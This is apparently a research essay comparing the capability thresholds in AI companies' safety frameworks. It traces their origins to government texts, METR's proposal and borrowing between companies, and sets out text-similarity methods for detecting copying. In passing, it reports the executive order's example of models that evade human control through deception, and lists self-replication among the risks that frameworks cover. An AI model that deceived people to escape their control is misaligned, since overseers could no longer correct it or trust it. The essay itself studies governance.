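The clearest way to distinguish shared evidence from imitation is to look at where thresholds are most alike. Companies that followed the evidence should agree most where it is strongest, while companies that imitated a leader because they were uncertain should agree most where it is weakest. The biological thresholds are more alike than the cyber ones, but this supports the shared-evidence explanation only if the evidence on biology is better. Researchers would have to assess the quality of the evidence separately, because otherwise they might treat the companies' agreement as proof that the evidence is good and then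 use that evidence to explain the agreement.

### Predictions that cannot decide the matter

Any of the seven explanations could account for thresholds with the same general meaning. Shared citations are only a limited sign that companies drew on common evidence, because a follower could copy a leader's references along with its threshold, and an adviser could bring the same reading list to two companies. A lack of citations is even less informative, because a company can use a source in a policy document without naming it.

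Publication dates have a similar weakness. Simmons and colleagues note that innovations typically spread along an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. A deadline such as the Paris summit's could produce the same rapid rise. Draft dates would be more useful than publication dates if companies released their drafts.

Members of an industry body may have more similar thresholds than non-members for reasons other than coordination. They may be larger, be based in the same country or hire from the same small group of specialists. Coordination is a more likely explanation if members' thresholds grow more alike after they join and those of similar non-members don't.

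Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a finding $E$ should shift the balance between two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{imitation} \mid E)}{P(\text{common evidence} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{imitation})}{P(E \mid \text{common evidence})} \times \frac{P(\text{imitation})}{P(\text{common evidence})}.$$

Suppose two thresholds would have the same general meaning 80% of the time, whether one company copied the other or each worked from the studies. Finding that they do leaves the odds of imitation unchanged, because the first ratio on the right is 1. Now suppose both documents contain the same arbitrary figure, which would happen 20% of the time if one company copied the other and 1% of the time if each worked from the studies. Finding that figure in both multiplies the odds of imitation by 20. These percentages are invented, but they show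 why a shared arbitrary detail can be more revealing than broad agreement. The figure still might not distinguish imitation from shared people, since one adviser could have put it in both documents.

Later revisions may make it easier to tell the explanations apart than first publication does, because fewer companies are writing to the same deadline. Gilardi notes that researchers can study how governments abandon policies as well as how they adopt them, and they can study companies that drop a threshold in the same way. If competitors drop theirs soon afterwards, shared evidence is a poor explanation unless a new study has appeared. When one has, simultaneous revisions could reflect either shared evidence or coordination.

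Shared evidence could still explain similar thresholds even if developers respond to it slowly. Simmons and colleagues expect governments to wait for strong evidence when changing course is expensive. A developer that has built tests and safeguards around a threshold might reasonably wait too.

Researchers have separated these processes when they had far more cases to study. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* examines three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It reports evidence of learning from earlier adopters, economic competition between nearby cities, imitation of larger cities and coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation was shorter-lived than the other three. If companies behave like cities, imitation should be easiest to see soon after a leading company publishes its thresholds, and matching revisions years later would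 need another explanation.

Only nine AI companies have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which is too few to test these explanations statistically. Researchers have to rely on details that are much more likely under one explanation than the others, such as an odd phrase that appears in two documents, or a revision that followed a competitor's when no new study had appeared.

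## Did governments supply the template?

Governments gave AI developers a deadline for publishing safety frameworks and an outline of what to put in them. But the central part of that outline, a threshold tied to safeguards and a possible halt, appeared in Anthropic's policy before it appeared in the main British and American texts. Governments also let each company set its own thresholds. Government influence can therefore explain much of the frameworks' shared structure, but less of the similarity between their biological thresholds.

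### From testing to thresholds

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House in July, set out voluntary commitments by seven companies. They promised to red-team, or have testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of, all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. The list of risks to test for began with biological, chemical and radiological ones, such as how AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". This is close to the idea behind the later novice-uplift thresholds, and it appeared two months before Anthropic published the first framework. But the companies promised only to test for the danger, without specifying how much help with a weapon would be too much or what they would do if a model provided it.

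In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) extended the scheme to more companies. The passage on red-teaming was almost identical, except that companies now had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

That same month Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government wanted answers in nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic answered under these headings in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

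On 27 October 2023 the UK government published its own account of the nine areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six of them came from the July commitments to the White House, and two more, on monitoring misuse and checking training data, were additions. Under the remaining one, responsible capability scaling, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those mitigations aren't ready. Between July and October, the focus of official texts had shifted from testing for dangers to deciding beforehand how to respond to them. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind during that period.

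Three days later President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, reproduces the definition in a report on open models. The definition's three examples are models that make it much easier for "non-experts" to develop, obtain or use CBRN weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and models that can evade human control through deception.

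The first example reads much like a novice-uplift threshold. However, the order used it to define which models counted as dual-use, whereas a threshold in a framework determines when the developer must add safeguards or stop.

### The UK paper beside the Seoul commitments

Seven months later, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. *Emerging processes* had divided responsible capability scaling into seven practices, and most have a clear counterpart in the commitments. The table uses the text of the commitments as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

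| UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and keep monitoring them | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assessment before training becomes more discretionary |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation | Seoul also asks companies to explain how they chose the thresholds |
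| Commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, then reassess the remaining risk | Explain how the company will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds | Companies need not name the mitigations for each threshold |
| Adapt mitigations to each stage of development and deployment | No separate commitment, though risk assessments should consider the context of deployment | Mostly dropped |
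| Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready | Do not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Preparation becomes a commitment, but only "in the extreme" |
| Share details with governments and other AI companies | Share further details with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate | Seoul no longer names other AI companies as recipients |
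| Set up internal accountability and external verification | Assign internal roles and resources, and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | External verification becomes optional |

The British government co-hosted the Seoul summit, so it isn't surprising that the commitments resemble its earlier paper. The signatories accepted the paper's main sequence of thresholds, mitigations and a halt, but the requirements around it became looser. This may be because sixteen companies on three continents had to agree to the Seoul text, whereas the UK paper needed no signatories.

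### Two frameworks beside the government texts

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, already contained the main sequence. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were, required stricter protections at higher levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It came out before the Seoul text and about a month before the UK paper, so neither can have been its source.

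Amazon is a better test of government influence because it published its framework in February 2025, after making the July 2023 commitments, answering the UK's questions that October and signing at Seoul. The framework has most of the same parts, although METR found no condition in it for halting development. The Seoul commitments cover halts to development as well as deployment, so Amazon followed the outline without adopting all of it.

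Amazon's dates also help to separate the effect of the UK paper from that of the Seoul deadline. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as having published replies on 27 October 2023. OpenAI published a framework within two months and Google DeepMind within seven. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took more than fifteen months, and all three published just before the Paris summit. Being asked about responsible capability scaling was evidently not enough to make these three write a framework. Promising to publish by a fixed date probably had more effect.

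Not every company that made that promise has kept it. Inflection AI, whose 2023 reply the UK Government also lists, signed at Seoul but has published no framework. Magic, by contrast, published its framework in mid-2024, months before officials added new companies to the list of signatories. It may still have been responding to Seoul, but it wasn't an original signatory and had made no promise there to meet the deadline.

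The Seoul text did not work as a strict template. All twelve companies with published frameworks have signed it, but some of their frameworks lack the capability thresholds or conditions for a halt that it specifies.

### What the outline left open

Companies without capability thresholds don't necessarily break the Seoul commitments. A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, deployment context or other relevant factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. Even xAI's test of how often a model refuses dangerous questions fits that footnote.

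Because so many options were available, the companies' preference for capability thresholds needs another explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported that capability thresholds had become the most common kind. The Forum considered them an indirect measure of risk, but more direct than the computing power used in training. It also described an alternative in which a company starts from outcomes it won't tolerate, writes scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether a model could uniquely enable any of those scenarios.

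This technical argument might have persuaded several companies separately. They could also have followed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose capability-based frameworks predate Seoul. The UK paper may have contributed too, since it advised companies to link their thresholds to dangerous capabilities. The Seoul text gave them no reason to prefer this kind of threshold over the others.

The commitments were even less specific about how much capability is too much. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a precise, common definition of the thresholds, and that each company would define its own before the summit in France. In the Forum post that reproduces the text, the author called the commitments close to the best possible, short of every company accepting one specific policy. But the author added that a checklist of the commitments doesn't capture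 where companies set their thresholds or whether their mitigations are sufficient, and considered both crucial to such a policy.

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions help with building biological and chemical weapons as one of the risks these thresholds would address. If officials had produced a common biological threshold before February 2025, that threshold would be an obvious explanation for the similar wording in the frameworks that followed. But more than two years after Seoul, Anterola and colleagues were still arguing for common minimum thresholds.

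Under the Seoul text, each company should explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. It should also define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. A company that did all this would disclose whom it consulted and which evidence it used, making the origin of its thresholds much easier to trace. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks low marks for defining acceptable risk, which suggests that few companies have explained their thresholds this fully, even though they readily adopted the idea of having them.

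### The lists of risks

The Seoul commitments don't name any type of weapon or attack that a framework has to cover. They refer to "severe risks" and mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect the developer's own models. The frameworks' common emphasis on biology and cyberattacks must have another source, possibly the texts of 2023. The next table compares the risks named in those texts with those in the twelve frameworks that METR examined.

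| Risk | White House, July 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | US executive order, October 2023 | Frameworks that cover it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | 6 |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | Only deception to evade control | 2 |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its reporting rules | 1, as a separate threat |

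The first two rows fit the idea that companies took their list from governments, but the others do not fit it well. Half the frameworks cover automated AI research, which none of the three official lists mentions. Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* summarised the July red-teaming list as "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on", yet only Magic treats self-replication as a separate threat. Some companies may have included it in a broader category, such as autonomy or loss of control, so the last row probably understates their interest in it. No similar explanation exists for automated research, so companies must have taken that risk from their own work, from researchers or from one another.

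The official texts closely resemble one another on weapons. The White House's July list and the UK paper both name biological, chemical and radiological risks, in that order, and leave out nuclear ones. The executive order adds nuclear weapons, which completes the set known as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Five of the published frameworks use the same set. However, CBRN was a standard term in defence and emergency planning long before large AI models, so a company could have adopted it without reading the order.

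Eight frameworks describe a person or group similar to the order's "non-experts". Magic's threshold mentions a non-expert, and Amazon's mentions someone who isn't a subject expert. Under the order, a model also counts as dual-use even when its developer has added safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous ability. Most frameworks similarly judge what a model can do before counting the protections around it, though xAI's refusal test does the reverse.

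The resemblance is weaker in the details. The order covers a model that helps with the design, synthesis, acquisition or use of a weapon, so help at a single stage could be enough, whereas Amazon's threshold requires help with both production and deployment. Four of the frameworks state a baseline, but the order's definition doesn't, nor does it explain who counts as a non-expert. Companies could have taken the general idea from the order, but they would have had to work out most of the threshold themselves or find it elsewhere.

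If companies had adopted novice thresholds mainly because the order encouraged them to, some might have reconsidered after it was rescinded. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About two weeks later, Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks, all with biological thresholds based on limited skill. This is only modest evidence against the order's influence, because the companies had probably drafted their frameworks by then and still had a Seoul deadline to meet. But the thresholds were still in place in December, when neither reason applied.

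Another clue is the UK paper's example of a risk threshold, in which a developer aims not to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. If companies had been filling in a government template, their cyber thresholds should be at least as similar as their biological ones, and fraud should appear often. But their cyber thresholds are less alike than their biological ones, and Meta's is unusual in including fraud and scams.

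### Who wrote the outline first?

British officials wrote in *Emerging processes* that frontier developers were already implementing some of the practices it described, and that others were ideas under consideration in academia and civil society. They had worked with companies, research institutes and civil society groups while writing it, and said the government was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of practices. The accompanying press release described responsible capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". Only Anthropic had published a framework by then, though other developers may have had similar policies in draft.

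The name supports the same conclusion. "Responsible capability scaling" differs by only one word from the "responsible scaling" in the title of Anthropic's policy. The UK was using the phrase by 5 October, when Anthropic replied, but the government's request and Anthropic's policy both date from September. The phrase could have come from Anthropic, from METR, which had proposed the idea earlier that year, or from conversations among all of them.

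The central outline therefore most likely passed from a nonprofit's proposal to a company's policy, then to the UK paper, the Seoul commitments and the companies that wrote frameworks afterwards. The Effective Altruism Forum post supports the later part of this route, because it describes the Seoul promise as an agreement to "make responsible scaling policies". That is one informed reader's view, though, and the people who negotiated the text may have seen it differently.

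The endorsements of the outline by Anthropic, the British government, sixteen signatories and Amazon are not independent if officials learned it from Anthropic and METR, and Amazon learned it from officials. The later endorsements are still evidence that officials and companies found no fatal objection, because the officials consulted widely and could have left the practice out, and a company could have refused to sign. But they don't show that either group would have invented the same system on its own.

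A strong argument for government authorship would need an idea that appeared first in an official text and later in the developers' frameworks. The best candidate is testability. The UK paper advised developers to define each threshold by specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It also recommended "buffer" thresholds, which would trigger action before a model reached the most worrying level. Officials conceded that evaluation science was too immature for fixed tests to detect every risk reliably, and they suggested also considering expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

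Companies have taken up the second suggestion more than the first. Google DeepMind's tracked levels and OpenAI's High level both trigger action before a model reaches the most dangerous level, although any developer worried about acting too late might come up with this independently. Companies agree on tests much less often, so their frameworks differ most on the point where the UK paper recommended the most precision.

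The origin of the concern about novices is less certain. The White House text of July 2023, which mentions lower barriers to weapons development, came out before any company had published a framework, so Anthropic's policy can't have been the original source. But seven companies agreed to that text, and its wording alone doesn't show whether some of them had brought the concern to the White House.

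### Government texts since Seoul

The UK's next contribution came too late to shape the main group of frameworks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute lists among its research, divides a good framework into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. The paper was submitted on 5 February 2025, in the same few days that six companies published their frameworks. Those companies can't have worked from the published version, though they might have seen earlier drafts or discussed the ideas with the institute.

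The paper also repeats the circular pattern of 2023, since Buhl and colleagues summarise the thinking of companies, governments and researchers. A company that consults the paper when revising its framework learns partly from its competitors, even if it cites only a British institute. Later legal texts, such as the EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53, put stronger pressure on developers, because a company can't simply ignore a legal duty.

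In the United States, some of the newer government standards are secret. An executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary security review. Marotta's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the designation as classified. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate such models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government was not publishing the resulting rules. If several companies revise their thresholds to fit unpublished government rules, outsiders could easily mistake the resulting similarity for copying or independent agreement.

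The most prominent recent text is public but contains no thresholds. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It runs to a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and signing was voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

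- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

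None of the four layers sets a capability level that would require more safeguards, or commits a company to halt. In this respect the Accord is closer to the White House commitments of July 2023 than to the Seoul commitments. It lists areas to watch and calls for controls, but has no rule connecting a test result to a decision. It is firmer than the Seoul commitments on external checks, because its signatories promise to use an independent evaluator, while the Seoul signatories promised only to explain whether outsiders take part.

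All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks before the Accord, so it can't have been the source of their existing thresholds. It also doesn't require NVIDIA, whose framework has no capability thresholds, to add any. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so any common threshold that results will be one they wrote themselves.

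## What does the wording show about borrowing between companies?

Governments left companies to write their own biological thresholds, so any copying should show in the wording. Microsoft's biological scale very probably derives from the framework OpenAI published in 2023. The evidence of copying is weaker for other pairs of companies. Some share a phrase, but it is unclear which company used it first, and Anthropic and OpenAI express nearly the same novice threshold in different words.

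Textual borrowing means taking words, scales or structure from another document, with or without naming it. It isn't necessarily misconduct, since a company that publishes a good definition may hope its competitors will adopt it.

### How researchers detect borrowing

The simplest method is to look for identical runs of words. A program lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document and counts the runs that appear in both. Short runs catch more borrowing but also more coincidences, so researchers usually try several lengths. The runs overlap, so one copied passage produces many matches. If the passage has $L$ words and the program looks for runs of $k$ words, then

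$$\text{matches} = L - k + 1.$$

A copied paragraph of 100 words therefore adds 96 matches at five words and 91 at ten.

Exact matching misses paraphrase. To catch it, researchers use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists, $u$ and $v$, by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

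A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The weakness of this method is that two people who independently have the same idea may also write sentences with similar embeddings.

Researchers can also compare which sources the documents cite. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of sources that both documents cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If one document cites four sources, another cites six and they have one in common, the score is 1/9, or about 0.11.

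### A common template in school guidance

Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, used all three methods on official advice about AI in schools. They collected 36 documents, totaling 1,539 pages, from 35 states and Puerto Rico. State education departments are largely independent of one another and were all responding to the same new technology, much as AI developers were when they wrote their frameworks.

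The researchers found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents. About 69 copied paragraphs of 100 words each would be enough to produce that many. They also found 88 shared sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98, which they treat as verbatim. Their cut-offs were 0.90 for near-duplicates and 0.80 for close paraphrase.

Much of the copied wording came from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a toolkit with model guidance for states to adapt. Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

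Citations alone would have made the documents look more independent. Although 28 of the 36 jurisdictions cited TeachAI, two-thirds of all sources appeared in only one document, and the average Jaccard similarity between two documents was just 0.13. Documents can have mostly different reference lists and still depend on the same template. Sources that look separate may also be connected. Code.org, another widely cited nonprofit, helped to launch TeachAI and co-wrote its toolkit, so a state that cites both has partly cited the same people twice.

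States also cited one another 61 times, but they acknowledged taking something specific in only eight cases. Wisconsin, for example, described some material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 citations were in lists of references or resources. Publishing early helped a state get cited but didn't guarantee it. Oregon published first, in August 2023, and is among the most cited. California followed a month later, yet only four states cite it. Publishing early is therefore weak evidence that a company's framework became the model for others.

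Memon and colleagues note that their counts of shared text don't show who influenced whom. West Virginia and Utah could share a phrase because one borrowed from the other or because both borrowed from TeachAI. The same is true of two AI developers, and a researcher who hadn't seen the common template would probably conclude that one had copied the other.

No comparable study of safety frameworks seems to exist. Stelling and colleagues review earlier work on frameworks and describe comparisons of common elements, scored ratings and analyses of gaps, but no measurement of shared text. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes, as future research, coding successive versions of companies' policies to see whether they become more permissive. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, use embedding-style similarity scores, but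 to compare public policy proposals with scoring criteria. A study of frameworks would take little work, since Zhu has already collected the public versions.

### Microsoft's scale and OpenAI's

Comparing a few passages by hand gives some idea of what such a study would find. The clearest case is how OpenAI and Microsoft define their highest biological levels. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set its Critical level at a model that "enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". About fourteen months later, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set its critical level at a model that gives meaningful uplift to an expert's ability "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat".

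The two companies use the same seven words in a row. A search for five-word runs would find three matches in this phrase, and a search for eight-word runs would find none. The rest of the scale is also similar, although seven matching words alone could be a coincidence.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | Gives no answer, or information that is already public |
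| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an existing expert develop a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop and deliver a new threat, or a medium-skilled person develop and deliver a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the work without human intervention | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |

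The names of the four levels are weak evidence of borrowing, because the software industry already rated security flaws as low, medium, high or critical. The shared content is stronger evidence. For both High and Critical, each company describes first an expert who makes something new, then a less skilled person who makes something less novel. Both companies score a model before and after mitigation and allow deployment only if the later score is medium or lower. Both also say that they "track" the categories on their lists.

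OpenAI abandoned much of this scheme two months after Microsoft published. OpenAI's April 2025 version has only High and Critical thresholds, and neither combines novices with experts. Microsoft's thresholds are closer in structure to OpenAI's 2023 text than OpenAI's next version is. Microsoft therefore probably worked from the 2023 text, or with people who knew it well, rather than arriving at the same scheme independently.

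Microsoft also changed a good deal. It defined an expert as someone with a PhD-level education, required help with delivering a weapon as well as developing one, and left out OpenAI's clause about a model that completes the work alone. It didn't adopt persuasion, one of OpenAI's four risk categories in 2023. It also added a screening stage that uses general benchmarks to decide whether a model needs a closer look. Microsoft evidently thought about OpenAI's text, so its agreement with OpenAI still has some value as evidence.

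The two companies' relationship makes it harder to say how the borrowing happened. Microsoft has been a major investor in OpenAI since 2019 and has supplied much of its computing power. Microsoft's staff could have read OpenAI's public document or discussed the scheme with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's 2023 text also encouraged others in the industry "to adopt similar approaches", which could be read as permission to copy. Microsoft doesn't mention OpenAI in the parts of its framework on capabilities, evaluation and mitigation, and it traces the framework's origin to the Seoul commitments.

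### When a shared phrase means little

The length of a match is a poor guide to its importance. The next table gives the longest run of identical words in each of several pairs of passages, ignoring punctuation and capitals and counting a hyphenated term as one word. The wording comes from quotations in METR's December 2025 comparison, except for OpenAI's 2023 text and some of Microsoft's.

| Companies and subject | Longest shared run | Words |
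|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Microsoft, techniques for refusing harmful requests | "This is an area of active research, and" | 8 |
| OpenAI (2023) and Microsoft, highest biological level | "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" | 7 |
| Anthropic and Magic, automated AI research | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" | 7 |
| Amazon and Microsoft, name of the weapons category | "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) weapons" | 7 |
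| Anthropic and Microsoft, cyberattacks | "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" | 5 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, automated AI research | "fully automate the work of" | 5 |
| Amazon and Google DeepMind, name for a threshold | "Critical Capability" | 2 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (2025), novice threshold | No two consecutive words | 1 |

The longest run of shared words is a cliché, and the name of the weapons category is a standard term that any company could have found in a defence manual. "Fully automate the work of" is ordinary English. A careful study would check how often such phrases occur in unrelated documents and discount the common ones.

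The eight-word run is a cliché, but it comes from passages in which both Anthropic and Microsoft discuss "harm refusal techniques", a less common expression. The two companies' cyber passages also give the same two examples in the same order, chains of previously unknown software flaws and then complex malware. Microsoft may therefore have consulted both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. But METR quotes the words from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and only the earlier versions can show whether Anthropic wrote them before February 2025.

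When two policies share wording, it is easy to misjudge which company copied the other. Magic and Anthropic both describe automated AI research as a "dramatic acceleration" in how fast effective computing power or scale grows, with seven identical words in a row. Magic did not necessarily copy Anthropic, even though Magic is a small start-up and Anthropic published the first framework. Magic's policy dates from mid-2024, and METR's index records no later update, while the Anthropic text comes from a later version of its framework. Magic could have written the phrase first, or both companies could have taken it from an earlier Anthropic version or from somebody else's draft.

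A company that revises its own document keeps much longer runs of identical words. OpenAI's Critical level in 2023 included a model that can be connected to equipment and complete the full engineering cycle of a weapon. The 2025 version repeats 21 consecutive words of that clause before the first change, from "CBRN" to "biological". None of the threshold passages that match across companies has a shared run nearly that long, so if companies borrowed from one another's thresholds, they rewrote what they took.

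Arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing than long phrases. OpenAI's highest level compares the threat to a "CDC Class A biological agent", but the CDC, the American public health agency, calls its most dangerous group Category A. If a second company had written "Class A", it would almost certainly have taken the term from OpenAI. None of the other companies' thresholds that METR quotes contains it. Microsoft used the words around the comparison but left out the comparison itself.

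G42's threshold shows a fainter sign of borrowing. It refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience", while OpenAI's 2023 text gave an "introductory undergraduate biology course" as its example of basic training. A search for shared five-word runs would miss this similarity, but G42 could have described a beginner without mentioning introductory biology. G42 and Magic also cover both novices and novel weapons in a single threshold, as OpenAI's High level did in 2023. This may just be the natural way to divide the problem, since a model can make attacks either easier or worse.

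### Similar ideas in different words

Anthropic's and OpenAI's novice thresholds are the hardest case for any method based on wording. They mean nearly the same thing, but the versions METR quotes share no two consecutive words. Anthropic refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", while OpenAI refers to "novice" actors and defines them as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background".

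In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also used different baseline years, 2023 and 2021 respectively. A company that copied a sentence would probably have copied the year too, unless it had a reason to change it. The different years, like the different words, suggest that each company wrote its own threshold.

Different wording doesn't show that two companies reached an idea independently. Staff at OpenAI could have read Anthropic's policy, agreed with the idea and put it in their own words, as professional writers normally do and lawyers may insist on. Both companies might also have heard the idea at the same meeting. An embedding score would probably confirm that the sentences are close in meaning, which an attentive reader can already see, but it wouldn't show why.

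Google DeepMind and Amazon share a label more than an idea. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centers on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Amazon calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Thresholds". "Critical Capability" isn't a standard term like CBRN, and Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, nine months before Amazon, so if one company borrowed the name, it was probably Amazon.

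The biological thresholds under those labels differ considerably. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, and Amazon's depends on what a non-expert could do. A company can evidently borrow a threshold's name and still decide for itself where to set it, so counting shared labels would make the frameworks look more dependent on one another than they are.

Distinctive wording shared by two companies' documents is evidence only that the texts have a common history. One writer may have read the other's text, both may have used a third text, or the same person may have worked on both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires dates, drafts or names. The shared wording also doesn't show whether the second company examined the evidence before it agreed. A lack of shared wording is even weaker evidence about borrowing, because careful paraphrasing can hide it.

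### METR's proposal and drafts

If the frameworks share a template, as the school documents did, METR most likely wrote it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an outside source, partly supports METR's claim to have originated the idea. Written when only four companies had published frameworks, it says METR played a "crucial role in popularizing" them and had set out five main components for them to include.

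OpenAI indirectly acknowledged borrowing from others in its first framework. It recognised "other organizations" for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and linked the phrase to a post on METR's website from 26 September 2023. Anthropic's framework was by then titled Responsible Scaling Policy, but OpenAI didn't name Anthropic. A company may find it easier to cite a nonprofit than a competitor. If so, a count of citations would overstate METR's influence on the frameworks and understate Anthropic's.

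METR has since written drafts that companies could use. It lists two in its index of published policies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* and *Example Safety and Security Framework*. METR describes both as "illustrative only" and says they aren't recommendations. On the same page, it offers to talk to developers considering writing a policy, but doesn't say which have accepted.

This case clearly resembles TeachAI's. A researcher could compare each framework with METR's drafts and look for long stretches of identical wording or odd details in common, as Memon and colleagues did with TeachAI's toolkit. The researcher would also need to check the dates, since METR could have based its examples on frameworks that companies had already published. Nobody appears to have reported the result of such a comparison.

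METR's influence is easier to see in the frameworks' structure than in their biological thresholds. Its proposal doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, or why Magic chose a pandemic agent. A company that took its whole outline from METR could still have set its biological thresholds independently.

### The advisers companies credit

Outside advisers could also have carried ideas from one company to another. Most companies say that they consulted experts, but few say whom.

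METR's quotations include one clear credit to an outside adviser. xAI says it developed its internal test of restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. That credit applies to the questions and doesn't show that SecureBio chose the pass mark. Magic promised to develop its evaluations with "input from relevant experts" but didn't name them. Anthropic said it would consult experts in cyber operations about a possible future threshold. G42 credits no adviser for its biological threshold or security levels in the passages METR quotes.

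The other credits are just as general. Microsoft thanked "both internal and external experts" for advice on its list of dangerous capabilities, and repeated the sentence unchanged in its February 2026 edition. OpenAI says in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it engages with subject-matter experts "across and beyond OpenAI". Meta bases the threat scenarios in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on exercises with internal experts and, "where appropriate", external ones.

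When companies report outside advice without naming the advisers, it is almost impossible to test whether shared advisers explain their similar thresholds. Few people know both biological weapons and large AI models well, so companies may have consulted some of the same specialists. If so, several companies' reports of outside advice would reflect the opinion of one group. A list of names would answer the question in most cases, though some specialists may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

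The school study suggests that even a full list would miss some influence, because people can use an adviser's template without the adviser taking part. Of the 22 jurisdictions that credited contributors, 21 cited a nonprofit, but only seven named one among those who had helped to write the document. Memon and colleagues concluded that outside expertise mostly entered through citation.

### RAND's security levels

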